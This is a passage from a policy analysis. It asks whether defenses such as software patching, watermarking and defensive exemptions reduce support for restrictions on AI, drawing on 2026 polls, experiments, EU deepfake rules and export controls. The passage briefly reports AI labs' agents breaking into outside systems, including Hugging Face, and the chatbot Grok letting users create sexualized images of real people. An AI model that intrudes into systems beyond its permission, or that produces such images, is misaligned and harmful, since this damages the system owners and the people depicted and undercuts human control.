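The temporary ban on more powerful AI would last until research proved such systems safe. The standards would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks, such as AI that helps make bioweapons or escapes human control. Under "no regulation", AI users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts.

Support for the ban on powerful AI fell from 63 to 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no rules. Support for banning local data centers fell by 19 points after a similar change. A milder safeguard can therefore draw a lot of support away from a stricter one, much as the green electricity plan did with a carbon tax. But these questions exaggerate the effect because voters couldn't choose both policies, and a voter who preferred standards might also have supported a ban.

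The standards in this poll are themselves restrictions, and respondents did not have to choose between a restriction and hardening. When the institute asked separately about cybersecurity requirements for AI developers, 71 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats supported them. We can't tell from this whether they would accept better security instead of limits on the technology.

A University of Maryland survey came a little closer to testing how defenses affect support for restrictions. It gave people arguments for and against regulating AI programs that make decisions, including the opposing argument that "the private sector can move faster than the government to address risks." Arguments for regulation did better, and 79 percent favored making programs pass a government test before use, compared with 81 percent in 2024. However, respondents saw only a promise that companies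 would deal with the risks, which is weaker than evidence that they have done so.

### An experiment that would offer hardening

A better test would start by asking several thousand people about AI policy, among questions on other subjects. A few weeks later, each person would read one of these, chosen at random:

- a news report on an unrelated technology
- a report that hospitals and power companies have patched most of the flaws that AI found in their software
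- a report that AI agents broke into a company's network
- the reports on both the patches and the break-in

Everyone would then rate the danger of AI-assisted hacking and the danger of people losing control of AI. They would also separately rate a licensing rule for AI developers and public funding for patching, so they could support both. Afterward, they would have to choose one, which would show how much a forced choice exaggerates the conflict between the two policies.

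If hardening weakens support for restrictions by making people feel safer, people who read the report on patches should see hacking as less dangerous and support licensing less, but their fear of losing control of AI should change little. If support for licensing falls while hacking seems as dangerous as before, a more likely explanation is that people have come to trust AI companies more. The group that reads both reports would show whether a visible attack cancels the effect of a visible defense.

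Researchers could also distinguish rational offsetting from excessive compensation by asking people what share of attacks they think the patches stop and comparing the answers with measured results. They could tell another group how many flaws remain unpatched, since similar information restored support for the carbon tax in the nudge experiments.

The experiment would need nearly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 65 to 60 percent. It would need about 9,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point fall, which could still decide a close vote.

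An existing study design could show whether people regard defensive investment and AI restrictions as substitutes. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of proposals that varied at random in their purpose (safety or innovation), who developed them (government or technology firms) and whether they were national or international. Researchers could add a funded patching program to some of the proposals. If including a strict licensing rule raised support for a proposal less when the patching program was also included, people would be treating the two as substitutes.

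### Public opinion during a year of patches and break-ins

In 2026, Americans could see defenses and attacks at the same time. AI-assisted patching began in the spring, and over the summer AI laboratories' agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face. Illinois's SB 315, California's auditing laws and a voluntary White House accord with AI companies followed.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could explain a change of up to about four points, so support probably did rise modestly.

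AI also became a higher priority, mostly after the Hugging Face break-in became public. In December 2025, 7 percent of people put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11 percent by August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October.

Other pollsters' figures also suggest a rise, but comparisons between pollsters are risky. Annenberg found 65 percent in early spring. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported 76 percent in October, from a survey of 2,980 people on whether the government was doing too little, but the two surveys drew on different panels. *AI poll results* (2026) reported in April that 75 percent wanted AI much or somewhat more regulated. Comparing that with Navigator's 66 percent in October would suggest that support had dropped.

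The break-ins are not the only possible cause. Opinion of AI was already worsening before the summer. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a clear increase from a year earlier. In the autumn, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and data centers became an issue in the midterm elections.

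Focus groups give some idea of how hearing about the Hugging Face break-in affected people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups, held in July and August. In July, moderators told participants that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of catastrophe, which did not convince conservatives. In August, moderators described the break-in instead, and participants who might have called such risks far-fetched took them seriously.

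Participants had supported the six proposed policies in July whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The break-in therefore seems to have changed how dangerous AI looked more than it changed support for limits, which had little room to rise. Most of the August participants had not already heard of the break-in, which had happened a month earlier. People who miss an attack on this scale could also miss a monthly list of patches. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, and Engagious was looking for messages that would persuade people to support regulation.

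The polls make it unlikely that a year of patching caused a large fall in support for limits on AI. Alarm over the break-ins could still have hidden a small effect. People may also have noticed the patches without feeling safer. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

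The White House accord doesn't seem to have reassured many people either. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey and Navigator's October poll, both taken after the accord, found large majorities for more regulation. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent included independent experts and only 21 percent included AI companies. To isolate the effect of the accord or of one break-in, researchers would need answers from the days just before and after it. *Support for AI Development* (2024) shows how to collect them with a short daily survey of American adults.

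### Why politicians reject or relax limits

The politicians best known for opposing strict AI rules have mostly given reasons other than better defenses. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". Someone who holds either view would oppose limits whether or not defenses such as patched hospital software were in place.

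Voters are less convinced by the argument about China. In Swartz's April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters favored careful development, while 2 in 10 favored moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

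Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the accord's form. AI companies have reason to prefer promises they can interpret themselves, and Trump said they had signed up to police themselves. Voters are suspicious of such arrangements. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43 percent of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

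Party loyalty also affects the answers, though how much depends on the question. Annenberg found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the government had done too little, while the AI Policy Institute found only a 5-point gap on mandatory standards. Annenberg's respondents were judging the government of the day, which Republicans were less willing to criticize.

Naming a political leader in a poll question may also affect support. ARI's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026) shows that 77 percent of Republican voters supported federal testing of advanced AI for national security risks, in a question that said "President Trump is considering" the plan. A month later, 65 percent of Republicans supported such testing in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The samples and wording differed in other ways, so Trump's name may explain only part of the difference. But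 if opinion follows party leaders this closely, a president who praised the country's cyber defenses while attacking AI rules could lower support for the rules by himself.

A legislator can also drop a rule that most voters like and lose few votes. By October, 21 percent of Americans put AI among their top five issues, but 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. Restrictions could therefore weaken while public support for them stayed high, and no one could tell why from polls alone.

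The timing of the state laws doesn't settle the matter either. Illinois and California acted after the summer's break-ins, but a bill that passes in the autumn may already have had enough votes in the spring. Legislators' changes to a bill could be more informative. If better defenses persuade them to relax it, they should weaken the sections on hacking first and leave those on bioweapons or loss of control alone. Lobbyists would be more likely to target the sections that cost companies the most. Legislators worried about China would tend to weaken rules that slow development, and party loyalty would produce votes along party lines. A researcher could compare successive drafts of a bill to see whether the sections on hacking changed after major patching announcements.

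## Watermarking and provenance commitments in place of limits on generative media models

Developers of image, video and voice generators can promise to mark their output as synthetic. A government could instead limit the generators, for example by banning some or requiring developers to block certain uses before release. If marking seems to solve the problem, voters and officials may lose interest in such limits. The green electricity nudge weakened support for a carbon tax in a similar way, but companies choose to mark their output and may do so partly to avoid stricter rules.

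### Voluntary programs and the demand for regulation

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied this possibility by telling voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programs. In these experiments, fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules.

In a working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported that the effect appeared "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined", but in the published version, the effect was strongest when all companies joined. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explains that companies might want this result because appearing to solve a problem themselves can persuade citizens, activists and politicians that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

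Dana and Nadler (2019) reported two studies on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. They found that a company's announcement of such a practice could raise, rather than lower, public support for a law requiring it. The effect varied with people's political orientation.

These findings may be compatible because Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the company was already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter rules. Voluntary watermarking could therefore make people more willing to require watermarks and less willing to limit the generators.

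Later experiments suggest that both effects are small. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two preregistered studies with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the US population. In one, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for a law requiring deposits on plastic bottles. The pledges improved participants' opinion of the company but did not make its position on the law meaningfully more persuasive.

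The other study tested voluntary action on a subject where opinions should be easier to change, because most people have no fixed view on it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 among participants who read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. These participants thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support, but they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support and partly offset the first effect.

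Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra's experiment in which a whole industry acted. They found no effect in the full sample, and a marginally significant drop of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. This result is a reason to doubt that a watermarking pledge would turn many voters against limits on AI. It is weaker evidence about officials, whom Malhotra and colleagues tested but Kim and colleagues did not.

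### When a pledge pays for the company and for everyone else

Companies may act before a regulator does even if they can change only a few minds. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of companies, activists who can organize boycotts, and a regulator. If the regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to forestall public rules, which saves administrative costs but causes delays. Companies benefit and activists lose. If no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves only to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit at the companies' expense.

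Companies might prefer to pledge watermarking together because a company acting alone may reduce the chance of a strict limit too little to justify the cost. In an invented example, a watermarking program would cost a developer $10 million, and a strict limit on its image generator, which has a 30 percent chance of becoming law, would cost it $100 million. If the whole industry adopts watermarks, that chance falls to 15 percent, which saves the developer $15 million on average and makes the program worth its cost. If the developer acts alone and the chance falls only to 28 percent, it saves $2 million on average, so it does better to wait.

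The program can still benefit the public. Suppose that deceptive media would cause 100 units of harm, that the limit would prevent 50 of them whether or not companies used watermarks, and that watermarks alone would prevent 10. If the limit has a 30 percent chance of passing without the program, the expected reduction in harm is 15 units. If the program lowers that chance to 15 percent, the expected reduction is 16 units. The public loses only if the program lowers the chance below 12.5 percent. A self-interested pledge can therefore reduce harm even if it makes a law less likely, provided that the watermarks work about as well as people expect.

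### What watermarks, provenance records and detectors can establish

An invisible watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels that people can't see but software can detect. A developer can add the pattern to a finished image or build it into the process that generates the image. If the pattern is built in, software may also be able to identify which model made the image. Similar methods exist for sound and video.

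A provenance record is information attached to a file about where it came from. Under the C2PA standard, named after the industry coalition that maintains it, the record can include the author, any AI tool used and the editing history. The record has a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if someone alters the signed information, so software can report the change. Camera makers can use the same standard to show that a photograph came from a particular camera.

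A detector works without the developer's cooperation. It is usually a machine-learning model trained on real and generated images. It checks an image for traces that generators leave and returns a score for how likely the image is to be synthetic.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it cannot establish | Common ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A particular generator, or one of a group, made or altered the image | Whether a claim about the image is false, or whether an unmarked image is real | The generator adds no mark, or editing damages it |
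| Signed provenance record | The signer vouched for this history, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the signer was honest, or whether someone staged the scene | The record gets separated from the image |
| Detector | The image resembles known synthetic images | Where the image came from, or whether it is certainly synthetic | A new generator leaves different traces, or someone disguises them |

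Provenance records are easily lost. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, note that a screenshot removes C2PA data, and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it when users share a file. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn had adopted the standard when they wrote. Even so, most social media platforms automatically labeled content made with their own tools but still relied mainly on users to disclose synthetic content, which someone who intends to deceive will not do.

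Detectors perform worse outside the laboratory, where images may come from generators they were not trained on or may have been altered to avoid detection. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe unfamiliar generators and altered images as unsolved problems, and they found no clear evidence that social media platforms relied on such detectors.

Even a good detector's warnings are often wrong when synthetic images are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are synthetic, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but flags 5 percent of genuine images. It flags 90 synthetic images and 45 genuine ones, so a third of its warnings are wrong. A platform can require a higher score before it labels an image, but more synthetic images will then go unlabeled.

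All three methods also depend on the attacker's choice of tool. A careless user of a commercial generator will leave the watermark in place, but a determined user can run a model with published weights and switch off the step that adds it. Marks are therefore most reliable on content from people who had little reason to hide its origin. They still help with the many fakes that spread because people share them in good faith, since the creator may not have bothered to remove the mark.

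### When a label makes unlabeled content more believable

Incomplete labeling can also change how people read unlabeled content. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied warnings on false news headlines. If only some false headlines carry warnings, readers may assume that fact-checkers have checked and approved the rest.

Readers can draw this conclusion rationally. Suppose a feed contains 100 true and 100 false headlines, and fact-checkers examine 75 percent of each and tag only the false ones. The 100 true headlines and 25 of the false ones remain untagged. An untagged headline is now 80 percent likely to be true, up from 50 percent before the tagging, so trusting it more is rational offsetting.

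Suppose fact-checkers tag only the false headlines they find in a set of 100 true and 100 false ones. If they examine 75 percent of the set, 25 false headlines remain untagged, and 80 percent of untagged headlines are true. If they examine only 10 percent, 90 false headlines remain untagged, and the share that is true falls to about 53 percent. A reader who still believes it is 80 percent is compensating too much. The remedy in the model of Pennycook and colleagues is to tag true headlines as well. If fact-checkers do this for the 75 percent they examine, 25 true and 25 false headlines remain untagged, so a missing tag is not evidence either way.

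An experiment in 2017 tested the prediction on 5,271 Americans. Each participant rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, half of the false headlines carried the "disputed" warning that Facebook was using at the time. Without any warnings, false headlines had an average perceived accuracy of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. With warnings, the average was 0.187 for tagged false headlines and 0.229 for untagged ones. The increase for untagged headlines offset a little over a quarter of the reduction for tagged ones. True headlines also became slightly more believable, a benefit of the same reaction.

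In a later experiment, 1,568 social media users decided which headlines they would share. One group saw "FALSE" stamped in red on three quarters of the false headlines. They were willing to share 16.1 percent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 percent of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8 percent of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps. Overall, the stamps still reduced sharing of false headlines to about 21 percent. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most true headlines, and they were slightly less willing to share unstamped false headlines than the group that saw no stamps.

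The researchers had told participants how the stamps worked and that headlines without one might not have been checked, so explanation alone does not solve the problem. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point in its review of labeling research.

Readers can also mistake an AI label for evidence about whether a story is true, when it describes only how an image was made. A real photograph of an old flood can accompany a false report of a new one, and a news site can illustrate an accurate story with a generated picture.

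Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested all four combinations of true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. Their 1,354 participants came from the European Union and the United States. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels and one saw some incorrect ones. Labels modestly helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. Participants rejected 84.9 percent of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not.

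However, people who saw labels were worse at rejecting false claims paired with human-made images and less willing to believe true claims paired with AI images. They were also slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels (0.41 compared with 0.47, on a measure where zero means guessing). That difference was only just statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels did not improve judgment than that they damaged it. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and the absence of one as a sign that it was true.

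About 76 percent of the survey participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5 percent did not. People can evidently value a safeguard that does little to improve their judgment. However, the survey measured belief in news posts, and a person who likes labels may also want strict limits on generators.

In other experiments, labels had limited effects. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a random sample of British adults saw a text labeled as AI-generated. The label made the text seem less accurate but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages attributed to an expert AI model were nearly as persuasive as those attributed to a human expert or left unlabeled. If both results hold more generally, a label on synthetic propaganda could make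 readers doubt it without stopping it from influencing them.

### From promises to legal duties

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to develop ways, such as watermarking, for people to recognize AI-generated content. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Later that year, California passed its AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free tool for detecting it.

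The European Union has gone furthest in turning the promise into law. Article 50 of its AI Act sets duties for providers, who supply the generator, and deployers, who use it. According to the European Commission's *Marking and labelling of AI-generated content*, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, using methods that are effective and robust "as far as technically feasible". Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

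The labeling duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that generators on the market by then had until December 2 to start marking their output, while newer ones had to comply immediately.

On June 10, the Commission published a code of practice with practical steps for meeting these duties (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote the code (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Companies can choose whether to follow it, but the duties apply either way. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference for proving compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). A voluntary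 code attached to a legal duty gives companies less room to forestall regulation than the American commitments did, because the regulation already exists.

This history is more consistent with Dana and Nadler's finding than with the idea that promises prevent laws. Companies promised to mark synthetic content, and legislators in California and Europe then required them to. The promises may have helped by making the requirement look feasible, which Kim and colleagues think is one way voluntary action can encourage regulation. But European lawmakers were working on the AI Act well before July 2023, so the order of events is weak evidence of the promises' effect.

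Nor does it show whether marking displaced stricter limits on the models. To establish that, a researcher would need a specific proposal, such as a bill to delay the release of voice-cloning models, and evidence that its supporters dropped it because of watermarks. A search through old bills would tend to underestimate the effect, since it would miss proposals that nobody introduced because watermarking seemed sufficient.

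### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate images

After requiring AI-generated media to be marked, the EU also restricted one kind of generator. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that nobody may sell, deploy or use such systems in the EU. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

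According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the ban covers services that lack sufficient protection against "nudification" as well as apps that advertise it. A general image generator can stay on the market, but its provider must prevent users from making such images with it. The ban does not affect ordinary legal nudity. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that editing an existing picture does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's body nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown.

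The ban was not in the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The chatbot Grok later briefly let users of the platform X create sexualized images of real people, including the Swedish deputy prime minister. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council, which represents the member states, then added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar one. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a report by Politico, says that the ban followed international outrage over the Grok images.

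Member states disagreed about whether to use the Omnibus for this purpose. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a new prohibition, with some reservations. Finland did not, because more additions could delay the rest of the package until close to August 2026, when companies needed to know which rules applied to them. The final regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated July 8. It entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

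The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* attributes the delay to the need to finish guidelines and technical standards, so it looks like a problem of preparation rather than a response to better defenses. Lawmakers relaxed this restriction, kept the marking duties and added a ban in the same bill.

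The United Kingdom, which had already made it a crime to create nude deepfakes of people without their consent, has also moved to restrict the tools for making them. Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* describes the government's plan, announced in December 2025, to make it illegal to create or distribute software that digitally undresses people.

### Why a label doesn't help when everyone knows the image is fake

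A fake recording of a candidate confessing to a crime does damage by making voters believe something false, so a label that convinces them the recording is synthetic removes most of the damage. Watermarks and provenance records can therefore reduce this harm directly, to the extent that they remain intact and people notice them.

Intimate images are different, because a label helps only with the harm that comes from people mistaking the picture for a real one. Suppose a man uses an app to make a nude picture of a woman he works with and sends it to their coworkers with a visible "AI-generated" label. Nobody believes the picture is real, but she still has to work with people who have seen it, and she never agreed to any of it. He may have made it to humiliate or threaten her, and he can still do that with the label on it.

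A platform could use a hidden watermark to find and block copies of a nudified picture, or an investigator could use it to identify the app that made the picture. Both happen after the picture exists, and the people who run nudification apps have little reason to add a mark that would incriminate them. Preventing the picture from being made requires a limit on the app or a block inside the generator.

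European officials made the same distinction when the ban took effect. Origo's *Vége a visszaéléseknek* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that neither removing the content after the harm is done nor being transparent about it is nearly enough. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

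The ban is therefore weaker evidence against risk compensation than it first appears. It shows that marking duties don't prevent legislators from restricting a generator when the harm is visible, the victims are sympathetic and marks clearly don't address the harm. If marking does reduce support for restrictions, the reduction should be largest where marks seem to solve the problem, as with election deepfakes, and smallest for intimate images. A ban on a voice-cloning model over its use in political deception, passed while watermarks were mandatory, would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

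A researcher could run a similar test on voters. Half of the participants would read that all major generators now mark their output. All participants would then rate two laws, one limiting generators that can imitate politicians and one limiting generators that can make fake nude images of real people. If the news about marking lowers support only for the law on politicians, people are responding to what marking can prevent. If it lowers support for both laws equally, they are also relying on marking to prevent a harm that it barely reduces.

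### Enforcing the ban

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to think tank figures reported by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Many of the sites may be outside the EU's reach in any case.

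Reducing access will take work by companies that don't make generators. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission immediately asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. An official of the human rights organization Witness wanted supervision to cover payment services too. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to "at least force" the large AI companies to think more about protective measures. In this case the restriction gives companies a reason to invest in safeguards, because selling a generator without adequate ones is now illegal.

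## Defensive-purpose exemptions in controls on intrusion software and pathogen research

Exemptions for defensive work can weaken a restriction while the law stays in force. If enough work qualifies, the rule no longer limits very much. This can happen without a repeal vote or a change in public opinion, so polls and voting records would not show it.

Exempting defensive work often makes sense because people who protect computers have to study how attackers break in, and people who develop vaccines have to handle pathogens. The exemption is rational offsetting if the work it allows prevents enough harm to justify the added risk. It becomes excessive compensation if officials overrate the work's protective value or underestimate how easily an attacker could pose as a defender.

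### What an inspector can check

An exemption can depend on the purpose of the work, the user, the activity or a technical feature of the tool:

| Basis | Example | What an inspector can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping a pathogen in order to develop a vaccine | Written plans, quantities, whether the equipment fits the plan | Intentions, and later changes of plan |
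| User | Selling a security tool to a bank or hospital | Identity, ownership, past conduct | What the user does with the tool, or who else gets it |
| Activity | Reporting a software flaw to the company that can fix it | The message, the recipient, the eventual patch | Whether the sender also sold the flaw to someone else |
| Technical feature | Exporting a debugger, which finds mistakes in code | The product itself | Why the buyer wants it |

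A technical test is the easiest to apply but separates attackers from defenders poorly, because they use many of the same products. A purpose test uses the right criterion but is the hardest to check, because a laboratory that grows a pathogen to test a vaccine may look much like one that grows it for a weapon. Most rules combine several tests, which makes cheating harder but adds paperwork for honest defenders.

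### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

About 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement, though each writes and enforces its own rules. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments, the members agreed on controls related to "intrusion software". The term covers software designed to get past a device's defenses and then take or change data, or make a program run an outsider's instructions.

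The members controlled the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. According to a presentation by the Singapore government, they left it out because every instance is different and because anyone who carried an infected device across a border might have violated an export rule. The definition of intrusion software excluded debuggers and some other tools.

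Security researchers argued that the wording still covered much defensive work. Companies pay penetration testers to break into company networks, and the testers use software that does what spyware does. The owner's permission makes the test legitimate, but the definition did not mention permission.

The control on technology worried them more because a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a license to explain it to the company. Published information was exempt, so the researcher could in principle have published the flaw without a license, even though criminals could then read about it. Delay was also a concern, because analysts in several countries may need to exchange notes within hours of an attack. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that the controls implicitly extended export rules to software flaws and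 exploits (methods of using a flaw to break in) for the first time.

Some of the alarm came from confusion. The digital rights organization Access Now called the controls "controversial and poorly understood", partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the list of controlled items, so someone who read only the definition could easily conclude that every exploit needed a license. But the controls also had practical effects. In 2015, Japan's version led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where the flaws contestants find go to manufacturers for repair.

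### The US proposal and the revised exemptions

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US Commerce Department's export control office, proposed rules based on the 2013 text. Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada, and would have had to submit a letter with each application explaining the product's technical capabilities. The bureau also planned to refuse most licenses for products that could use flaws unknown to the software's maker, although these are the flaws defenders most need to study.

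Companies and researchers sent in more than 200 comments, most of them critical. The bureau dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the government decided to renegotiate the international text.

In December 2017, the members agreed to exclude technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They also excluded products limited to basic software updates and narrowed another entry to cover "command and control" of intrusion software.

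The new exclusions depend on purpose, activity and recipient. Vulnerability disclosure means sharing information about a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or for coordinating the fix, to get it fixed. An inspector can check whether the recipient maintains the software and whether a patch followed. A researcher who sells the same information to a spyware company does not qualify. The two exclusions apply only to technology, so a spyware company can't use them to export a finished system.

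The United States adopted its own controls in October 2021, along with a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a license. The exception excludes embargoed countries and many government customers elsewhere. Private customers in China qualify only in limited cases, for example if they are banks or hospitals, or if the export is for reporting a flaw or responding to an attack. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes the exception as so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help with only "a narrow subset of export transactions".

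The United States introduced ACE in 2021 together with its control on intrusion software, so ACE did not loosen an existing control. The 2015 proposal was stricter but never took effect. The 2021 package therefore tightened the rules in force, although some of the products already needed approval because they contained encryption.

A final rule in May 2022 added ACE's restriction on malicious use to the older license exception for encryption. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) explains that the lack of this restriction had created a potential loophole for certain products. Thompson Hine's *BIS Finalizes Cybersecurity Export Control Rule* (2022) notes that an exporter loses the encryption exception if it "knows" or has "reason to know" about a prohibited use, essentially one that compromises a computer system without its owner's permission. The restriction therefore depends on permission, which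 the 2013 definition had left out. An investigator can look for evidence in contracts, emails and the customer's record, though a careful customer will leave little of it.

### Why the spyware trade continued

If exemptions for defenders explained the spyware trade, companies should have been exporting spyware as flaw reports, incident response or security testing. The best-known cases look different:

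- **Hacking Team:** this Italian company held a general license to export to dozens of countries until the government revoked it in 2016. Leaked files had shown the year before that its customers included Sudan's security service.
- **NSO Group:** Israel's defense ministry licensed exports of the company's Pegasus spyware. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although it draws on the same control lists.
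- **FinFisher:** German prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023 with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the necessary license.

Governments approved the exports in the first two cases, and in the third, prosecutors allege that managers evaded the rules. Hacking Team's general license predates the 2017 exclusions. Permissive licensing and weak enforcement therefore explain these cases better than defensive exemptions do. A stricter definition of "vulnerability disclosure" would not have stopped a ministry from approving a sale to a foreign intelligence service.

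These cases can't rule out some abuse of the exemptions. An exporter that relies on ACE generally decides for itself whether it qualifies, so there would be no rejected application to expose a dishonest exporter. A company could also send a foreign buyer a series of exploits and call them test results. To find out how common such abuse is, investigators would have to audit a sample of exporters who never applied for a license.

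### Protective purposes in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, has a broader purpose test. Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

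The wording lets a country keep a pathogen to develop a vaccine or test a detector. It also covers new agents without a list having to be amended. An inspector could measure the quantity held, and a vaccine laboratory would struggle to justify a very large stock, but the Convention has no inspectorate. Members exchange annual declarations about their biodefense programs, and nobody routinely checks them.

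A dispute in 2001 showed how broadly a government could interpret the protective purpose. The New York Times reported in September that US agencies had been running secret projects to assess biological threats. The CIA had built and tested models of a Soviet-designed germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had built a small production plant from commercially available equipment and used it to make harmless substitutes for biological agents. Another Pentagon agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

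Officials said all of this was defensive and legal, because the country couldn't prepare for weapons it did not understand. Critics replied that the ban on weapons and delivery equipment contains no express exception for protective work, so the bomb was harder to justify than the vaccine test. Supporters could answer that a model bomb built for a defensive test isn't designed for hostile use. Both readings depend on the builders' purpose, which outsiders could not check.

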